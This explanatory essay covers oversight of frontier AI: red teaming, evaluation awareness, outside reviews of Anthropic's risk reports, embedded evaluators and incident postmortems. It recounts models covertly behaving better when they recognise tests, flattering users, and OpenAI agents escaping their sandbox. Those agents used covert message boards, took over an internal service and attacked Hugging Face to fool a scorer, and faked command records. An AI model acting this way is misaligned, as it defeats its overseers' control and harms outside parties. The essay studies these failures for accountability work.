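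Some fixes carry over to new situations. Microsoft did the later training of its Phi-3.5 models only in English, yet the red team found that the models also refused harmful requests surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. Developers can find out how far a fix carries over by keeping some of the red team's successful attacks out of training and using them to test the trained model.

AI developers also replace their products much faster than aircraft makers do, and a test of one model may be a poor guide to the next. Old attacks can still show whether a new model has an old weakness. Zou and colleagues tried a selection of successful attacks on models from outside their competition, and many still worked. But resisting old attacks is weak evidence of safety, so each new model also needs new ones. Dziemian and colleagues point out that attackers who adapted to their target have broken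 defences that had stopped every attack in earlier tests.

### When a model recognises the test

Nuclear plant guards who know that a mock attack is coming can prepare for it. Similarly, an AI model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it, which is called evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and changing behaviour because of it. It cites evidence that the most capable models can tell records of tests from records of real use much better than chance.

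A model's written output is the easiest of these to measure. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can use a second AI model to search it for remarks about being tested. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), developers typically measure awareness this way for system cards, the reports they publish about new models, but the resulting rates may be unreliable.

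Recent rates of written awareness are often low. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models with hints about which answer someone preferred. Eleven showed written awareness less than 5% of the time in every version of the experiment. The average was 2.7% when the hint came from the user and 0.9% when it came from a software tool. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), which tested whether models exploit loopholes in their tasks, also reports an extremely low rate of written awareness. It adds that models are probably sometimes aware without writing it down, so the true rates could be much higher.

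Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarises the main results. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that written awareness, where a model writes that it is being tested, had little effect on how several publicly available models answered benchmark questions. Aranguri and Bloom found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests in a safety test. Both findings may be right, since they concern different models and tests. In another experiment, training models on documents about how safety tests work made them score as safer without any written awareness. This is a drawback of publishing test methods, because a published description could end up in the next model's training data.

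Even a modest number of clean tests is good evidence if the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. Suppose that a model would misbehave in 1% of situations, and that testers put it through 1,000 of them. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour at all is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.004%.

Now suppose that the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only 100 tests can reveal anything, and the chance of a perfect record rises to

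0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

No model is known to follow a rule this simple, but the example shows why many clean results can be much weaker evidence than they seem. Making the tests harder for the model to recognise would help more than running more of the same kind.

Developers have begun to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. In their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. They also altered the model's written reasoning and found that it took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being in a test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising tests rather than from a general change in its behaviour.

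Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to make the model less likely to treat a scenario as a test, then placed it in scenarios designed to tempt it into misbehaving. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports that in some cases this made the model more likely to misbehave. The model had therefore looked somewhat safer in ordinary tests than it did under the intervention. The intervention might also have changed other aspects of the model, so the difference is not an exact measure of how it would behave in real use. Outside assessors could repeat the check only if the developer gave them access to the model's internal workings.

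## Outside review of AI developers' safety claims

Outsiders also depend on a developer to show them why it believes a model is safe. Since 2025, Anthropic has published its reasons in risk reports, which contain arguments and evidence about how much danger its models pose. It has also asked outsiders to test some of these reports. This is the closest AI companies come to a design review.

In a risk report, the developer divides its conclusion into claims that a reviewer can check one at a time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little harm. The report also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models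 recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. It includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this is hard to call independent because Claude is Anthropic's own AI model.

Outside review of AI developers' safety claims is only partly comparable to design review. AI developers have no common success criteria like NASA's, they choose their own reviewers, and under these voluntary arrangements they can release a model whatever the reviewers conclude.

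*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these documents, written as practice for duties that Anthropic might later impose on itself. It concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own and contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's safety arguments, and its review of one from February 2026 is a detailed example of what an outsider can find.

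### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The worry is that a model that can do research by itself could speed up work on AI or weapons faster than people could respond.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reconstructs Anthropic's argument, which treated AI research as an early proxy for other kinds of research. A model that could not replace an AI researcher was therefore presumably no danger in biology either. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer rule anything out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

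The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 0.1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%. Even if everyone had chosen that answer, the result would have shown only that nobody thought the chance was 50% or more, not that they thought it was "very low". METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

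Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer from the rest. Anthropic followed up with these five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one person who did not directly answer.

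Anthropic checked only the answers that implied more risk. Checking surprising answers is reasonable, since people do misread questions, but if any of the other 11 people had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out. The follow-up could therefore only lower the apparent risk. Perkin-Elmer had been similarly one-sided in doubting only the instruments whose readings indicated a problem. METR saw summaries of the follow-up conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed people hard, and rated the one-sided checking a minor issue.

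The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, a level in Anthropic's safety rules, and staff were told in the first line that their answers would help to rule that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought more neutral wording would be better.

METR also considered the sample size a minor weakness. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers had believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would have included none of them about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶). But asking more people would not help much if they all misjudge what AI can do. In a trial METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower.

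Two of METR's objections concerned Anthropic's reasoning rather than the survey. First, AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, ran experiments and analysed results while people only chose the direction, progress might still become dangerously fast, and a survey about replacing a researcher would not rule this out. Second, Anthropic gave no argument for its assumption that AI research would become dangerous before other fields. METR thought the assumption was probably correct but said it lacked the expertise in biology and other fields to check.

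METR concluded that the published evidence was inadequate, yet it agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic had privately supplied further evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. METR was persuaded by its own testing and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Evidence from public use is not available before a release, so by METR's standards, a board reviewing only Anthropic's report in February should have sent it back.

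### Two corrections, three months later

METR's review started on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a confidential supplement to the report. METR sent a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and its final text on 27 April. It published the review on 8 May, more than ten weeks after the risk report and about three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The survey had asked what the model might be able to do within three months, so that period was already over. By then Anthropic also had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

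METR wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for two corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic was to make clear that one person had never directly answered the question, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the software improvements, as in the survey. These corrections would make the report more accurate but would not strengthen its evidence. METR advises readers to use the original version, which is sensible because the updated one leaves out the mistakes the review caught.

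METR also recommended a larger survey and better measures of how fast AI research was moving. Unlike a NASA review board, METR could not require the developer to answer each point in writing. A developer can quickly fix a report's wording and leave the harder recommendations until the next report.

In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review the methods of its experiments for estimating how dangerous a modified version could become. OpenAI adopted some of the experts' recommendations and declined others. In October 2025, METR published details of its own recommendations and how OpenAI had responded to them. The process resembled a preliminary design review because OpenAI could still change the experiments. METR's publication also lets readers judge whether OpenAI had good reasons for rejecting any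 of METR's advice that it declined.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August report. The first dealt with misalignment, a risk for which Anthropic had raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it made no cuts, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic had read them.

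For the second, much deeper review, METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing internal data and interviewing staff to find out how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. METR also said that Anthropic's public report understated how much progress was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

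METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wide range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate, and the lower end would be a much less striking finding. He also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read her colleagues' work and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own rules.

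METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check most of it. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers how much they have to take on trust, but they still have to rely on METR's account of the evidence, much as they would otherwise have had to rely on Anthropic's.

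The timing had not improved either. This review appeared 12 weeks after the risk report and 16 weeks after the date the report applied to. METR had far more material to examine than in the spring, so some delay was reasonable. But an early-warning threshold is meant to give people time to act, and if Anthropic's models had crossed it by July, the public lost almost four months of that time.

### Evaluators inside the company

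An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's. The evaluator could follow a model's development as it happens instead of reading about it in a finished report. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same.

In a small pilot inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, two AI safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several new weaknesses in it, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. They worked under escort, on OpenAI's devices, which never left the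 premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI had the right to redact, and the researchers could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's agreement with the evaluator METR, announced on 15 October, gives six METR employees desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and safety practices, and can require redactions only in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the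 redacted content. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague.

METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier have less access than METR but similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

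OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could covertly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice.

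Apollo's terms are the best documented, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training gave the models no incentive to subvert OpenAI's control. Apollo will publish two reports and can list the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

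| Arrangement | Scope | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of the February report (March–May 2026) | One section of one report | The report, extra documents and answers to questions | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR and Redwood inside OpenAI (July–August 2026) | The monitoring of OpenAI's internal agents | Code, documents and some technical staff, under escort | A broad summary, with redactions they could not independently disclose |
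| METR inside Anthropic (from October 2026) | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | No veto, and narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo inside OpenAI (from November 2026) | Four claims about covert subversion | Selected models, training data, records and researchers | Two reports, with redactions and a limit on using what staff say |

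### Talking to the staff

Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo could check the system's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo can say that it declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since a casual remark may be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have been saying.

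Apollo may talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She says of such conversations in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), "They help you find your blind spots." OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

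The critics have the stronger argument. A visitor to Perkin-Elmer who was restricted to approved contacts might never have met the staff who were worried about the mirror. Altman had also promised "employee-like access", and employees can usually talk to colleagues without permission. Mowshowitz, who praises OpenAI's choice of assessors, concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge.

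Employees also have to be willing to talk to assessors. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned and publicly criticised the company's approach to safety. Mowshowitz mentions in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that OpenAI fired three of its safety researchers in the same week. The dismissals are disputed and do not on their own show that OpenAI punishes candour, but an engineer wondering whether to tell an assessor about a problem is likely to have them in mind. Aviation eased the same fear by having pilots report to NASA instead of to their regulator.

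### Money and relationships

METR accepts no compensation for assessing risks. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. AI companies do give it access to models and let it use them for free, which it needs for its research.

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. According to Clubic, Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators include holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough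 to survive without Anthropic, but its evaluation team might still hesitate to endanger a partnership that Accenture values.

Goodfire's role at OpenAI is closer to consulting than to review, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, though it may expect another bid.

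METR faced pressure despite its financial independence. In early 2026 it assessed the risk of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is unusually frank about the compromises involved. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It did both partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR stands by its conclusions.

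The option to leave silently is a more serious problem than the veto Anthropic held over METR's review of the February report. Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that it was doing the review, so people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. If a company leaves a study without anyone knowing it took part, readers see only the companies that were content to stay, and may conclude that the whole industry is safer than it is.

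### Secrets worth keeping

The companies have good reasons to limit what outsiders see and publish. Evaluators often work for several competing developers, and a detail about how one company trains its models could be valuable to another. Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive and treated both incidents as near misses.

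Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a further reason for the redactions in November. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what was speeding up Anthropic's research risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes his full statement. The argument is a good one in this case, because the evidence for the danger would also show others how to increase it. But McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so an outsider cannot tell whether the redactions were made for safety or for profit.

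Controls on material are easier to justify than controls on conclusions. Requiring evaluators to use company devices that stay in the building makes leaks less likely without affecting what they may say. The same is true of Anthropic's arrangement with METR, under which even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. A veto over the final report also protects secrets, but it protects the company from embarrassment as well. NDTV reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic seems to have accepted this distinction by October.

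The nuclear regulator can read the industry's confidential inspection reports. If a government body with suitable experts could likewise read METR's unredacted assessment, it could check the assessment independently of Anthropic and METR without giving competitors useful information.

### What the law requires

The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary. In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies signed an accord at the White House that committed them to using independent outside auditors. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its November agreements. The accord gives nobody a legal right to enter a company or demand its records.

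California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators, if any, took part, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators.

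Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by red teaming, but developers may do this themselves. A voluntary code of practice commits its signatories to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. This power is the closest of these rules to a compulsory audit, but the Commission does not have to order evaluations at regular intervals.

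A law that made audits compulsory would also have to settle who chooses and pays the auditor. A legal duty did not make the Boeing employees who certified parts of the 737 MAX independent of Boeing. If AI developers could pick from a list of approved auditors, they might favour the most lenient. A regulator could instead assign the auditor and charge the developer a fee to cover the cost.

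## Investigating AI incidents

AI companies also write postmortems. Two from 2025 dealt with faults in widely used products, and in both cases the company had trusted its own measurements over what people told it.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April, began withdrawing it three days later, and published a detailed explanation on 2 May. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another signal that had limited flattery. The model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it early seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy to weigh against the good results,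 so it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

Like Roger Boisjoly before Challenger's launch, the testers were worried but could not quantify the danger. OpenAI responded by allowing problems with a model's behaviour to block a release even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users. Accepting qualitative evidence gives testers more influence, but vague unease is often mistaken, so someone still has to decide how much of it should stop a release.

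In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude had got worse. Anthropic's postmortem traced the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. The first sent some requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, but a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The second bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third could exclude the most probable next word when the model generated text. Engineers had exposed it by removing an old workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

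Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on noisy tests. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the tests missed much of what users were noticing. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. The three bugs produced different symptoms at different rates, which made the complaints look unrelated. Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the servers its customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints.

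Both companies investigated themselves, so readers mostly have to trust their accounts of the causes and fixes. But users could see the symptoms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff saw signs of a much more serious problem weeks before anyone outside the company knew about it.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must exploit a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they exchanged messages through an internal service that supplied them with software, found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models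 and datasets.

OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. The trouble had begun in May, when agents in training runs received tasks that depended on files they could not reach. On 12 May one of them left a note asking other agents for a missing file, and the notes grew into a message board. OpenAI's staff then noticed parts of the problem on four occasions:

| Date | Who noticed | What they learned | What they did |
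|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | OpenAI describes no action |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after a security alert | Agents in an ExploitGym run were using the software service as a message board and a route through the network | Advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after the service failed | Agents had gained administrator control of the service | Took it offline and closed the known weaknesses, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
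| 19 July | Incident responders, after another security alert | Someone was using internal accounts in unusual ways | Began stopping ExploitGym runs that day, and linked them to Hugging Face the next |

By early July, several groups at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem. The responders of 27 June had identified the message board, and another team had seen it a month earlier, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it or understand its significance. This is another example of what Vaughan called structural secrecy.

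OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff let the June run continue. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the staff may have taken signs of hacking to mean that the test was working as intended. The decision to resume on 7 July is easier to understand, because responders had rebuilt the service, removed a password that many agents shared, blocked the weaknesses they knew about, and told the software's developer about a flaw. But they had closed the agents' route without dealing with why the agents were looking for one, which Argyris and Schön would have called single-loop learning. Soon after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they then exploited a different flaw that nobody had known about.

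OpenAI's security tools did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data. A separate attack, by agents on OpenAI's internal systems, triggered the alert on 19 July. Without that second attack, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its part in the break-in.

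OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. A large company investigates many security alerts, and OpenAI has not published how many similar ones turned out to be harmless. Without that number, outsiders cannot judge how unusual the June alert looked to the person on call, however damning the signals look in a table. The events of 5 July are harder to excuse, because by then responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service.

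One of OpenAI's changes directly addresses the June decision, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Monitoring software now searches agents' written reasoning and actions for dangerous behaviour, and pages staff at any hour about the most severe cases. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Someone therefore has to show that it is safe to continue, which is the burden of proof that NASA's managers reversed before the Challenger launch.

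OpenAI says that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, OpenAI developed the system knowing what the agents had done, so detecting the same incident is a fairly easy test. A better test would include unfamiliar incidents and count false alarms, since staff who receive too many may start dismissing them quickly. OpenAI also removed the software service from the research environment, which hospitals would class as a strong action.

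### Two explanations of the same attack

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on the same day that OpenAI published its own. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board in July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased research model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved.

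Both reports blame impossible tasks for much of what happened. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and some of these may have no solution. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

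OpenAI traces the rest of the problem to training. The research model had learned to be very persistent, and it was sometimes rewarded for cheating or for breaking into parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use. Such behaviour and serious unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during at least one of the training runs that produced the model. OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training agents to work together using an approved tool.

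The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR concluded that the agents had already worked out how to generate the flag for any task. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did this within four hours. The agents believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's version of the test did not include such a check.

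The difference affects which remedies make sense. Keeping solutions where agents cannot find them would help prevent theft, but these agents already had the solutions and were trying to hide how they had got them. Stricter scoring might lead to more tampering if the agents still faced tasks they could not solve honestly. Removing the impossible tasks would help under either explanation.

The reports are also hard to reconcile on whether agents falsified records. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which agents made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. Both could be right if the logs accurately recorded false outputs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so neither report resolves the discrepancy.

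### What the investigators could not ask

An agreement limited the investigators to seven questions and to events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the evidence they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The questions covered what the agents had done, how they had reasoned, and whether they had worked together or concealed anything. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident, whether its planned fixes would work, or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

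OpenAI did not pay METR, but for the investigation it provided free computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any information that was not already public. The investigators' private report included more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

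The investigators call the arrangement an "excellent precedent". OpenAI brought them in before its own investigation had finished, and nine of its researchers answered their questions in some depth. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third they received 1,196, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. METR traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that had sent them, and estimated from this that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

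Critics replied that three people and six days were far too few for an incident of this size. They objected to the choice of dates because agents had taken over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure both before and after the period the investigators studied. They also pointed out that OpenAI could redact the report and decline to invite the investigators next time. Some wanted powers like those of the NTSB, which does not need an airline's permission to investigate. METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but says it stands by its conclusions.

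The public learned much more from this investigation than it would have from OpenAI alone, including a different explanation of why the agents acted as they did. But its scope was too narrow, as critics have said. The investigators examined the agents and not the organisation, so the only account of why staff let the June run continue, or restarted evaluations on 7 July, comes from OpenAI, which says it is still reviewing its own response. Much of what previous disaster inquiries found most useful was about organisational decisions like these.

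Neither OpenAI's report nor METR's reproduces the prompt that OpenAI gave the agents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits it. METR does describe the instructions, in which OpenAI told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used another method. The agents therefore had a clear rule, which they discussed at length while looking for ways around it.

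### How to investigate an AI agent

On 28 July 2026, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR proposed a much broader kind of investigation. It wanted AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal. METR did not regard the Hugging Face incident as an isolated case, because it had already documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

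An investigation of this kind would first establish which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It would then look for the origins of the behaviour in training and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove them. The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this:

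| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main research model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, without direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
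| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| An assessment of the planned fixes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had also suggested that narrower investigations could establish basic facts quickly, and the one at OpenAI did. The danger is that a company will conduct only the quick investigation.

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan, in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), divide the possible causes of an incident into three kinds of factor. System factors are properties of the agent, such as its training data. Contextual factors are features of the situation, such as a malicious instruction hidden on a web page. Cognitive factors are errors in how the agent handles the task, such as misunderstanding a request. To identify which factors contributed, an investigator needs logs of the agent's activity,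 documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep this material and give it to investigators on request, because public incident reports usually omit it.

For the Hugging Face attack, the system factors would include training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, and the contextual factors would include the impossible tasks and the shared service that let the agents communicate. The agents' mistaken belief about the scorer would be a cognitive factor. Sorting the causes this way discourages an investigator from stopping at "the model misbehaved", much as a wider analysis of a software outage looks past the engineer who changed a setting. But the on-call staff's decision in June does not fit easily into any of the three categories, so investigators would also need to ask what people in the company knew and why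 they acted as they did.

### Better evidence, and easier to falsify

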